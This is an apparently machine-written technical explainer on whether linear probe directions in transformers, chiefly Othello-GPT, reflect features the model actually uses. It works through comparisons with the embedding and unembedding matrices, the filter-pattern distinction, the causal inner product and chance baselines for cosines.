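# Do linear probe directions reflect what a model uses? Testing them against the embedding and unembedding matrices

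## Linear probes, Othello-GPT and the question of use

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. The network's weights stay frozen while the probe learns to predict a chosen fact, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a square on a game board is empty. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the fact in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

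A probe's success leaves open whether the network uses the fact the probe detects. One test is to compare the probe's learned direction with the network's weights, especially the embedding matrix, which brings in the input, and the unembedding matrix, which produces the predictions. This work began with Othello-GPT, a small network from 2022 for the board game Othello, and a 2023 reanalysis of it.

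### Inside a transformer

The Othello network is a transformer, the same kind of network as today's language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and moves in the Othello one. Its embedding matrix, W_E, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. At every position in the sequence the model looks up the vector of the token there, and that vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another through it. Leaving aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers can mostly fold into the neighbouring weights, the stream after L layers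 is a plain sum:

x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here x_0 is the embedding, a_k is what the attention heads of layer k add, and m_k is what the MLP (multilayer perceptron) of layer k adds. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this sum as central to the field because it lets researchers split a model's computation into separate contributions.

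Attention heads move information between positions. A head projects the stream at each position down to a short vector, takes a weighted average of these vectors over the current and earlier positions, projects the average back up to full size and adds it to the stream at the current position. Each MLP neuron works within a single position. It takes the dot product of the stream with its incoming weight vector, then applies a function that lets positive values pass and shrinks most negative ones to nearly zero. It multiplies its outgoing weight vector by the result and adds that to the stream.

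The unembedding matrix, W_U, is applied last and has one row for each output token. The dot product of a row with the final residual stream is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Despite its name, W_U does not undo the embedding. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. There, the product W_U W_E has to predict the next token from the current one, whereas an inverse would just return the current token.

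### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe looks much like a miniature unembedding. Suppose the question is whether square A4 is empty, black or white. The probe is then a matrix W with three rows, each as long as the residual stream, and for an activation x it outputs

p = softmax(Wx)

The probability of "empty" is exp(w_empty · x) divided by the sum of the same expression over all three answers. Each row of the probe's weight matrix is a probe direction, the weight vector for one answer. Training adjusts the rows until the probabilities fit the known answers on a large set of examples, and researchers then score the probe on examples not used in training. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the rows, because adding the same vector to all three shifts every score equally and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

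Researchers can also use probes with a hidden layer, which can detect patterns that no weighted sum will find. A linear probe's failure is therefore only weak evidence that a structure is absent. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the structure may be present but not recoverable by linear means. A probe may also fail because the researcher tested for the wrong fact, as the history of the Othello network shows.

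### Othello and Othello-GPT

Othello is played by two players, Black and White, on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of one or more opposing discs is enclosed between the new disc and another of the player's own. The enclosed discs flip to the player's colour. A player with no such move forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

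In Othello's opening position, with letters for the rows and numbers for the columns, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. Black may play C5 because this encloses the white disc on D5 between two black discs, which flips it. A1 is also empty, but Black can't play there because a disc there would enclose nothing. A disc may flip many times in a game, and a single move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so working out a square's colour takes much more than knowing who played there. It is easier to tell whether a square is empty, because a square outside the centre is empty only until somebody plays on it.

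Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of such moves. It has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 2,048 neurons, and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, where nobody plays. Some later versions add a token for a forfeited turn. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, count 25.3 million parameters in the model, far fewer than a language model has.

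Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million synthetic games of random legal play. Since these games follow no strategy, the model learns which moves are legal but not which are good. It never receives a board, and nothing in its input indicates that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 140,000 championship games, but later work mostly uses the synthetic one.

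Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the same network before training. To rule out memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate rose only to 0.02%. The network must therefore have some internal substitute for the rules. Cao and colleagues sort the rules into three conditions: the square is empty, the move flanks opposing discs, and it is the right player's turn. An ordinary program would check all three against a representation of the board, and Li and colleagues looked for such a representation inside the network.

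### From black and white to mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong even at the best layer, only modestly better than the 26.7% error of linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had errors as low as 1.7% on the trained network, but stayed above 25% on the untrained one. The researchers concluded that Othello-GPT does represent the board, but in a way that is nonlinear in some essential respect.

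Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, overturned the last part of that conclusion by changing the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, and kept the label "empty". They trained a separate linear probe for each layer and tested on 1,000 held-out games. The table gives the probes' accuracies in per cent at stages of the residual stream from early to late, using the paper's numbering.

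| Stage | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| x¹ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| x² | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| x³ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| x⁴ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| x⁵ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| x⁶ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| x⁷ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The linear probes for black/white/empty reach an accuracy of only about 75% here, a few points below Li and colleagues' best result, and they do not improve in deeper layers. With the new labels, a linear probe reaches 99.6% and outperforms the nonlinear probe at every layer shown.

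The change of names matters so much because "mine" and "yours" swap every turn, while "black" and "white" do not. Suppose the network stores the owner of a square along some direction v, adding +v when the disc belongs to the player about to move and −v when it belongs to the opponent. If a black disc on D4 is not flipped, the stream contains +v when Black is to move and −v one move later, when White is to move. A linear probe has a single weight vector w for "black", so its score goes from w · v to −(w · v) even though the label has not changed, and any gain from v on Black's turns is canceled on White's.

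Adding information about whose turn it is would not let a linear probe recover a disc's colour. If m is +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and s is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, then the disc's colour (+1 for black, −1 for white) is s × m. No weighted sum of s and m equals this product, but a hidden layer can compute it. Nanda guesses that the nonlinear probes had learned to do this in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the post that first reported the finding.

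The clue had come from neurons that seemed to fire on every other move. One responded to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse colours on even moves. Nanda then trained two sets of linear probes with the old black and white labels, one on odd moves and the other on even moves. Each set was nearly perfect on its own half of the moves, and the directions of one set were close to the negatives of the other's, as expected from the sign flip.

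It also helps explain the 75% figure. The relabelling doesn't change which squares are empty, so the old linear probes could still detect those. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty. A probe that always told empty squares from occupied ones and guessed the colour at random would score 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or about 76%.

The finding has held up. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) and Cao and colleagues both report 99.4% after layer 5, and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) report 99% in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. With three possible answers for each of 64 squares, a full set of probes has 192 directions in a 512-dimensional space. Researchers can compare these directions with the model's weights.

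### Decodable and used

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the network reaches its predictions. One is that the probe may compute the answer itself. Nanda gives the extreme case of a "probe" powerful enough to extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from scratch. It would score perfectly on any network that only stores its input. Using a linear probe reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. As Li and colleagues note, whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves played, so a linear probe for "A4 is empty" may need only a record of the move A4 in the residual stream. Colour is harder to compute this way, but in *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) finds that a baseline that tracks who placed each disc and ignores every flip still scores about 80%, which is higher than the linear black/white/empty probe's score but well below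 99.6%.

Even if the network did compute the fact, the result may be a by-product of some other calculation, unused by any later component. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless another layer actively removes it. A probe will therefore find the information whether or not anything else in the network uses it.

A probe's accuracy does not show whether a model uses the information being probed for. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count the objects in an image. Halfway through the network, probes recover little of the count from the tokens that cover the objects, yet patching those tokens, which means swapping in activations from another run, changes the model's answer. At the final layer, a probe can recover the count accurately from the same tokens, but patching them no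 longer changes the answer.

Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right in Othello-GPT with the earliest layer at which applying the unembedding gave the right set of legal moves. If the network computed the board and then used it to find legal moves, the board should come first. From about move 30 onwards, however, the legal moves often came first, and did so more often towards the end of the game. The pattern remained when the probes had to get only 90% of the squares right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares remain empty. Changing the represented board still altered the predicted moves in these late positions, but the network cannot have derived those early answers from a complete board that it had not yet computed.

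Doubts about probing have led some researchers to avoid it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) worry about spurious correlations, so they trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and aligned the models' representations with one another. They found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. This helps address the concern that a probe may create the features it appears to find, but it doesn't show that the models use those features, because all seven could have learned them as a by-product. Barez and colleagues' approach to probes is probably sensible. They treat a good score as a reason to suspect that a model uses a fact, to be tested by other means.

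There are three ways to check whether a model uses a probe direction. Researchers can compare the direction with the model's weights, to see whether the embedding adds anything along it and whether the neurons or the unembedding respond to it. They can run controls, which show how much of the probe's accuracy, or of its match with the weights, would have appeared anyway. They can also intervene, changing the activation along the direction during a run and seeing how the predicted moves change, as Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both did successfully.

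## What alignment between a probe and the model's weights can show

Transformer components read from the residual stream by taking its dot product with a fixed vector, and write to it by adding a multiple of a fixed vector. The vector a component uses to measure a feature is its read direction for that feature, and the vector it adds to express the feature is its write direction. An MLP neuron's incoming weights are its read direction, and its outgoing weights are its write direction. The vectors in the embedding matrix are write directions, because the model places them in the stream. The rows of the unembedding matrix are read directions, because a logit is the dot product of a row with the final stream. A probe is also a read direction, because it measures the stream without adding to it.

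Comparing a probe with the embedding matrix therefore sets a reader against a writer, and the result has a direct meaning. If w is a probe direction and e_t is the embedding of token t, the probe's score after L layers is

w · x_L = w · e_t + w · (a_1 + m_1) + … + w · (a_L + m_L)

The first term is the token's contribution to the score at its own position, before any layer is applied. If it is large, part of the probe's answer comes directly from the input, but if it is close to zero, the layers must have supplied the information. Neither result shows whether any later part of the model uses it.

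The unembedding comparison is closer to the question of use, but it is harder to interpret because the probe direction w and the unembedding rows are both read directions, and the model never computes the dot product of two read directions. If w is an exact positive multiple of u_t, the unembedding row of token t, then the probe's score and the token's logit rise and fall together on every activation. In general, their covariance over a dataset is wᵀΣu_t, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the final activations. This is proportional to w · u_t for all pairs of vectors only if the activations vary equally in every direction. Adding w to the final stream changes the logit by w · u_t, but that uses a read direction as if it were a write direction. The model itself expresses the feature through a write direction d, which a probe does not supply. As Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Why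 Linear Interpretability Works*, adding λd changes the logit by λ(u_t · d).

### Tied weights

Some language models use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. W_U is then the transpose of W_E, so the model uses the same vector to add a token to the residual stream as an input and to score it as an output. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended this practice, called weight tying, because it saves parameters and improved their models' predictions. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), weight tying is still standard in many small and medium-sized models, including Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, while DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 keep the matrices separate.

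In a tied model, both comparisons give the same cosine. A probe may align with the vector for "Paris" because the word "Paris" in the input writes along that direction, or because the model is about to predict "Paris", and the cosine can't distinguish between these explanations. The second is more likely. Press and Wolf found that a tied matrix develops more like the output matrix of an untied model than like its input matrix. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo et al., 2026) finds that the output objective also dominates in transformers. But this is a tendency of the matrix as a whole, so it doesn't establish which explanation is correct for any single direction.

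### An exact probe can miss the write direction

Even a perfect probe need not point along the direction in which the model writes the feature. Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, and the model writes feature a along (1, 0) and feature b along (0.6, 0.8). The activation is then

x = a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8) = (a + 0.6b, 0.8b)

Taking the dot product with a's write direction, (1, 0), gives a + 0.6b, which mixes the two features. To measure a alone, a probe needs a dot product of 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with b's write direction, (0.6, 0.8). Only (1, −0.75) meets both conditions. Its length is 1.25, so its cosine with a's write direction is 1/1.25 = 0.8, even though the probe measures a without error. In general, if two write directions in a plane have cosine c, the exact probe for either feature has a cosine of √(1 − c²) with that feature's write direction. For c = 0.95, this is only 0.31.

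Because of this mismatch, a researcher who adds the probe for a to the activation to increase a also changes the readout of b. The exact probe for b is (0, 1.25), so adding (1, −0.75) raises the readout of a by 1.56 but lowers the readout of b by about 0.94 (1.25 × 0.75). Adding (1, 0) instead would raise a by 1 and leave b unchanged. Researchers have seen this kind of spillover between squares in Othello-GPT.

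The two exact probes are the rows of the inverse of the matrix whose columns are the write directions. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether probes for trained networks can be built in a similar way. They modelled each hidden state as a sum of items bound to roles (such as "actor" bound to "subject") and fitted a linear map from these sums to the network's activations. They then constructed probes from the pseudo-inverse of that map, without training them. The constructed probes largely matched the accuracy of trained ones, both on number sequences in small recurrent networks and on simple sentences in models such as Qwen3-8B and OLMo2-13B. Both kinds of probe were less accurate at the same positions in the sequences. This shows that inverting the map is enough to get a working probe, but it doesn't prove that trained probes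 are inverses of the write map, because two equally accurate probes can point in different directions.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had already met the same problem in classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. One records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Someone who read these weights as a map of where the signal occurs would wrongly conclude that it is in both channels.

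Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter and the vector along which the signal appears in the data a pattern. In a transformer, the filter corresponds to a read direction and the pattern to a write direction. Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern for a single filter w is proportional to Σw, where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the data. In the two-feature example, if a and b are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, Σ has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying Σ by the probe (1, −0.75) gives (1, 0), which is a's write direction.

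The conversion depends on a and b being uncorrelated. If their correlation is ρ, the result is (1, 0) + ρ(0.6, 0.8), which includes some of b's write direction. Othello players can only place discs next to existing ones, so whether a square is empty is correlated with whether its neighbours are. A pattern computed for one square is therefore likely to include some of the write directions for the squares around it.

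Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested the distinction between filters and patterns in vision networks. They inserted artificial features into images, such as a timestamp on some photographs of melanomas, and measured each feature's true direction by comparing activations with and without it. Filters separated the two groups of images better, but patterns aligned better with the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined most closely.

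A probe's weights and its pattern can point in very different directions in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 probes that classify hidden states as recovering or failed on 25 tasks. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference between the average activations of the two classes, but this is weak evidence because the two vectors are always parallel for a probe fitted by least squares. The weights also varied more than the patterns when the researchers retrained each probe on different parts of the data. The least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, against 0.99 for the patterns. The cosine between a probe's weights and a row of W_U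 therefore depends partly on the examples used to train the probe.

The probe direction also depends on how the probe is regularised. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) describes a continuous family of directions that runs from the discriminant direction Σ_W⁻¹Δμ to Δμ itself, where Δμ is the difference between the class averages and Σ_W is the covariance within the classes. A regularisation strength λ sets the position between the two. The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations, whose average variance per dimension is about 0.01 in the LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in the Gemma model. Setting λ = 1 would therefore give a direction close to Δμ in LLaMA but regularise much less in Gemma. Two researchers could compare probe directions with the same weights and get different cosines because they regularised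 differently.

### What the raw cosine leaves open

Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding matrix W_U leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, as it does for the rows of a probe, but it can change the cosines between rows. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), whose cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine between a probe row and an unembedding row can therefore depend on two arbitrary shifts, one in each matrix.

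Mean-centring subtracts the average row from each row, which removes any vector that all rows share. For a probe with the three answers "empty", "mine" and "yours", the centred row for "empty" points in the same direction as the difference between the "empty" row and the average of the other two, a contrast that affects the probabilities. Centring also forces the rows to sum to zero. This has little effect on sixty perpendicular rows of equal length, whose pairwise cosines become −1/59, but if there are only two rows, they always end up exactly opposite. A vector added to every embedding does change what the layers receive, so centring the embeddings has a different purpose. It removes what all tokens have in common so that the comparison concerns their differences.

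Changes of basis are harder to deal with. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that they affect read and write directions differently. If we replace every activation x with Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, a write direction d becomes Ad, but a read direction w has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw for the readouts to stay the same. This preserves the dot product w · d but generally not the cosine. In the two-feature example, suppose A keeps (1, 0) in place and sends (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). The exact probe for a becomes (1, 0), so its cosine with the write direction rises from 0.8 to 1, although every readout stays the same. For two read directions, even the dot product can change, so comparing a probe with the unembedding matrix depends more on the choice of basis than comparing it with the embedding matrix.

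Normalisation layers limit which matrices a transformer can absorb into its weights without changing its behaviour. Without that limit, cosines in the residual stream would mean very little. Each layer divides the stream by a measure of its size, and in general only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling leave the result of that division intact. These all preserve cosines, so a cosine is a real property of the trained network, though another network with the same behaviour could have a different one. Yao and colleagues accept this, and ask researchers to show that a geometric finding is stable across random seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything beyond the one network.

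Normalisation also changes which vector reads the stream. Before the unembedding, layer normalisation subtracts the average entry of the stream, divides by the standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned gain g and adds a learned bias. Apart from a constant, the logit of token t is then

P(g ⊙ u_t) · x / σ

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and P subtracts a vector's average entry from each of its entries. The read direction in the residual stream is P(g ⊙ u_t), so a probe trained on the stream belongs next to that vector and not next to the raw row u_t. Gains of 2 and 0.5 alone would turn a row (1, 1) into (2, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the original. The factor 1/σ varies from one activation to the next, but it is the same for all tokens at a position and does not change their order.

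Training may also make cosines more meaningful than the objective requires. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when gradient descent trains two vectors u and v together to minimise exp(−u · v). Each vector moves in the direction of the other, so their sum grows, their difference shrinks, and they end up aligned. In the paper's simplified model of next-token prediction, this pulls a concept's direction in the context representation towards its direction in the unembedding. The argument covers only one part of the training problem, so it gives a reason to expect some alignment at the output but doesn't guarantee it for any particular feature.

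### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) works out how measuring a concept relates to changing it at the last step of a language model. For the concept male → female, the paper takes the direction common to differences between unembedding rows, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man". It proves that this direction's dot product with the model's final vector is proportional to the log odds of "queen" against "king", so the direction measures the concept. Changing the concept requires a second direction. Adding it to the final vector raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as capitalisation. The second direction must therefore be perpendicular to the measuring directions of all those other concepts, just as a's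 write direction (1, 0) is perpendicular to b's exact probe (0, 1.25).

To convert one kind of direction into the other, Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product of two measuring directions with what they call a causal inner product:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows over the whole vocabulary. Under this product, the measuring directions of independently variable concepts should be perpendicular, and multiplying a measuring direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives the direction that changes the concept. In the two-feature example, suppose the model has four output tokens, one for each combination of a = ±1 and b = ±1, whose unembedding rows are ±(1, −0.75) ± (0, 1.25). Then Cov(γ)⁻¹ has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). This matrix equals the data covariance in the filter-and-pattern calculation, so it again turns (1, −0.75) into (1, 0).

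The method worked well in LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction. The direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, although the researchers had not trained a probe on those passages. When they added the converted male-to-female direction to the final vector for "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the top prediction, and at the strongest setting "king" dropped out of the top five.

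The perpendicularity is weaker evidence than these interventions. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the reported geometry almost everywhere, including where it should not appear. The formula also assumes that concepts that can vary independently are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing among the inner products that would satisfy their theorem. They do not cover intermediate layers, where most probes are used. The method cannot be applied to Othello-GPT unchanged, because the model's 60 unembedding rows can vary in at most 59 of the 512 dimensions and their covariance matrix therefore has no inverse. A researcher would have to restrict the method to those dimensions or add regularisation.

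### How large a cosine chance produces

Whether a cosine is large depends on how large it would be by chance. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, which is the variance because the mean is 0. The standard deviation is about 0.044 for the 512 dimensions of Othello-GPT and about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions, a common size in language models.

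A cosine of 0.2 is thus more than four standard deviations from zero in Othello-GPT, though it would be negligible in three dimensions. The number of comparisons also matters. Comparing 192 probe directions with 60 unembedding rows gives 11,520 cosines, and we should expect about one of them to fall beyond ±0.18 even if all the vectors were random.

This baseline is probably too lenient, because the vectors in a trained network do not spread evenly over all dimensions. If both vectors lay within the 59 dimensions in which the centred unembedding rows can vary, the standard deviation would be 0.13, about three times as large. A fairer test compares a probe's cosine with its own token to its cosines with other tokens. A perfect match also does not always give a cosine of 1, since the exact probe has a cosine of 0.8.

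### The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem

Saurez and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect linear structure wherever a model reads linearly. They call a feature f communicable if it takes the same value in at least two contexts and if a weighted sum of the outputs of a linear part of the model, such as the unembedding, recovers its value in every context. In symbols, there is a vector φ such that

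φᵀ W_U h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

where h(c) is the hidden state and g turns the feature's value into a number. Their Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem holds that the part of h(c) relevant to f then lies in a subspace that is the same for all contexts.

In the proof, w = W_Uᵀφ, so the readout is w · h(c). Two contexts with the same value of f must give the same readout, so their hidden states can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues then split each hidden state into a relevant part, which produces the readout, and a remainder perpendicular to w. The relevant parts span the subspace.

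This split is not unique, although they describe it as such. In the two-feature example, the exact probe (1, −0.75) gives a = 1 for the activation (1, 0). The relevant part could be (1, 0), or it could be (0.64, −0.48), which gives the same readout and leaves a remainder of (0.36, 0.48), perpendicular to the probe. The split becomes unique if we require the relevant part to be parallel to w, but then the subspace is the line along the read direction. The theorem then shows only that a fixed linear readout has a fixed read direction, and does not locate the write direction.

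The greater difficulty for the question of use is that the theorem assumes linear reading, so it cannot show that the model reads a feature merely because a probe can decode it. The definition of a communicable feature doesn't help either, because it requires only that some φ exists, whether or not the model computes that combination of logits. In a language model with far more tokens than dimensions, the unembedding rows normally span the whole space, so every direction w equals W_Uᵀφ for some φ. Any feature that a linear probe decodes exactly from the vector entering the unembedding, in every context, then counts as communicable. The condition is more demanding in Othello-GPT, where 60 unembedding rows cannot span 512 dimensions.

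To test the theorem, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the linear unembedding. They also trained a linear probe on the same hidden states without letting it influence the network. The MLP head reached about 95% accuracy, while the linear probe reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the network arranged its embeddings in a circle, a known solution for this kind of arithmetic. The linear probe succeeded in all of those runs and in no others. The experiment is good evidence that a nonlinear head can use information that a linear probe mostly misses. It doesn't test whether a probe can find information that the network never uses.

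Their other test compares tokens with descriptions. If "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" express the same feature, their representations should share a direction. For each attention head in LLaMA3-8B, the researchers compared the output for a class name with the average output for descriptions of the same class and of other classes. The output for the name was closer to the average for its own class in 91.5% of heads for countries, 97.6% for animals, 86.0% for cartoon characters and 89.6% for emotions. These high rates support the idea that names and descriptions produce similar activations. But the test only compares attention head outputs with each other, so it does not show what later components use from those outputs.

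Saurez and colleagues also used the names' directions as classifiers without any training. The best head in LLaMA3-8B classified 84% of animal descriptions and 83% of country descriptions correctly. In GPT-2 Small, the figures were 25% and 38%, against chance rates of 17% and 20%. These figures are all somewhat inflated because they come from the best head for each task.

### Use without alignment, and alignment without use

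A model can use a feature whose probe direction has no alignment with the unembedding, because later components may convert the feature into a direction that affects the logits. Suppose the probe direction w is perpendicular to every row of W_U, and an MLP neuron has w as its incoming weights and u_t as its outgoing weights. When the feature is present, the neuron fires and raises the logit of token t. The feature therefore affects the prediction, even though the cosine between w and u_t is zero. Most of the network lies between an early-layer probe and the output, so a low cosine there is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature. Researchers have tried to account for the layers in between by replacing W_U with a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in an intermediate activation affect the output.

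A probe direction also doesn't have to align with the embedding for the model to use it. The layers have to compute which player owns a disc, and they may write the result along a direction that no embedding vector shares.

Alignment also does not establish that the model uses the feature. The model may write the feature only weakly along w, so that it barely changes the logit despite a high cosine, or a later layer may cancel its effect. The probe may also have learned a correlated feature. Park and colleagues point out that a probe for language could learn something about gender if French text in the training data is disproportionately about men. That probe could align with the unembedding rows of gendered words even if the model represented language and gender entirely separately.

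In Othello, the most troublesome correlation is between a square's state and the model's prediction. Every legal move goes to an empty square, so a high logit for A4 is strong evidence that A4 is empty. A late-layer probe for "A4 is empty" can therefore become more accurate by aligning with the unembedding row for A4. The alignment would then arise because the probe detects the model's prediction, and the cosine similarity would not distinguish this from a case where the model used the emptiness of A4 to make that prediction.

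## Comparing probes with token embeddings

The embedding comparison works best for a fact that follows almost directly from the input. In Othello-GPT, "A4 is empty" is such a fact, because A4 stays empty until its token appears in the sequence. To track this, the model only has to carry a record of past moves forward to the current position, without working out any flips. This involves so few weights that researchers can multiply them together and look at the result.

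### The "empty" circuit in Othello-GPT

At the position where a player plays A4, the residual stream starts with the embedding of A4. At the position five moves later, it starts with the embedding of another token, and only attention heads can bring in information about A4. A head's query and key matrices determine how much weight each position gets. Its value matrix V projects the stream from 512 dimensions to 64, and its output matrix O projects the result back to 512. Researchers who follow Elhage and colleagues call the first pair of matrices the QK circuit and the second pair the OV circuit.

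The attention weights are positive numbers, so they can lengthen or shorten a move's contribution but can't turn it. Apart from the effects of layer normalisation, the direction a first-layer head writes for a move therefore depends only on the token and the trained weights, and nobody has to run the model to find it. Nanda and colleagues calculate it for each move m and each first-layer head h as

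PLAYED_h(m) = e_m V_h O_h

where e_m is the embedding of m, written as a row. They then take the cosine between PLAYED_h(m) and the probe direction for "m is empty". They restrict the test to the first layer because a record of past moves needs no earlier computation. Averaged over the 60 playable squares, the cosine is −0.862.

The cosine is negative because PLAYED_h(m) enters the stream only after somebody has played m, so it has to lower the score for "m is empty". Before the move, the probe has to output "empty" without any signal from m's token. Nanda and colleagues' probe has no bias term, so this default output must come from something else in the stream, such as the positional embeddings (vectors that mark each place in the sequence) or the first layer's biases.

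It is unclear which head the figure describes. The paper's formula takes the maximum cosine over the eight heads, which is the one closest to zero when all are negative. On that literal reading, −0.862 is the average for the head with the weakest negative cosine on each square. Nanda and colleagues probably meant the head with the strongest negative cosine, since they write that they expected a high negative value. On the literal reading, the result would be much stronger. All eight heads would have to write similar vectors for the same move, because two vectors that each have a cosine of −0.862 with a third must have a cosine of at least 0.49 with each other. Picking the best head cannot explain the result on either reading, because with random vectors in 512 dimensions, the most negative of eight cosines would average only about −0.06.

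The probe's accuracy also jumps at the point where these heads write. Nanda and colleagues used the probe only to separate empty squares from occupied ones on 1,000 held-out games. It was right 76.8% of the time just before the first attention layer and 98.9% just after it. Before that layer, the stream contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence, and the probe does little better than guessing from the move number alone. In a game without forfeited turns, 60 − n squares are empty after n moves, so guessing that every square is empty for the first 28 moves and occupied after that is right about 73% of the time.

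The weights show what a head would write if it attended to a move, but not whether it attends to that move in real games. To check this, Nanda and colleagues took 4,569 partial games that included A4 and replaced A4 with another move, keeping the games legal. They projected each first-layer head's output onto the probe directions for A4 and compared the probability of "empty" between the two sets. They had to treat the two players' A4 moves separately, because heads 4 and 7 attend only to one player's moves and heads 1, 3 and 8 only to the other's. A single head from either group misses about half of the moves. If −0.862 describes only the best head for each square, it does not measure how well the heads for the other player's moves match.

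The calculation shows that the information enters with the tokens and that the first attention layer spreads it to later positions. It doesn't show that any later layer reads the information, because only the researchers' probe reads it in the calculation. The evidence that the model uses it comes from interventions. Nanda and colleagues erased discs by pushing activations towards "empty", and the predicted moves changed accordingly.

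### Why the raw embedding need not match

A poor match between the probe direction and e_m itself would mean little, though that comparison would be simpler. At later positions, the stream contains e_m only after it has passed through V and O, which can change a vector's direction. Suppose that in two dimensions the embedding is (1, 0), the probe direction for "empty" is (0, 1), and the head turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The raw embedding has a cosine of 0 with the probe direction even though the circuit works perfectly and the head's output has a cosine of −1.

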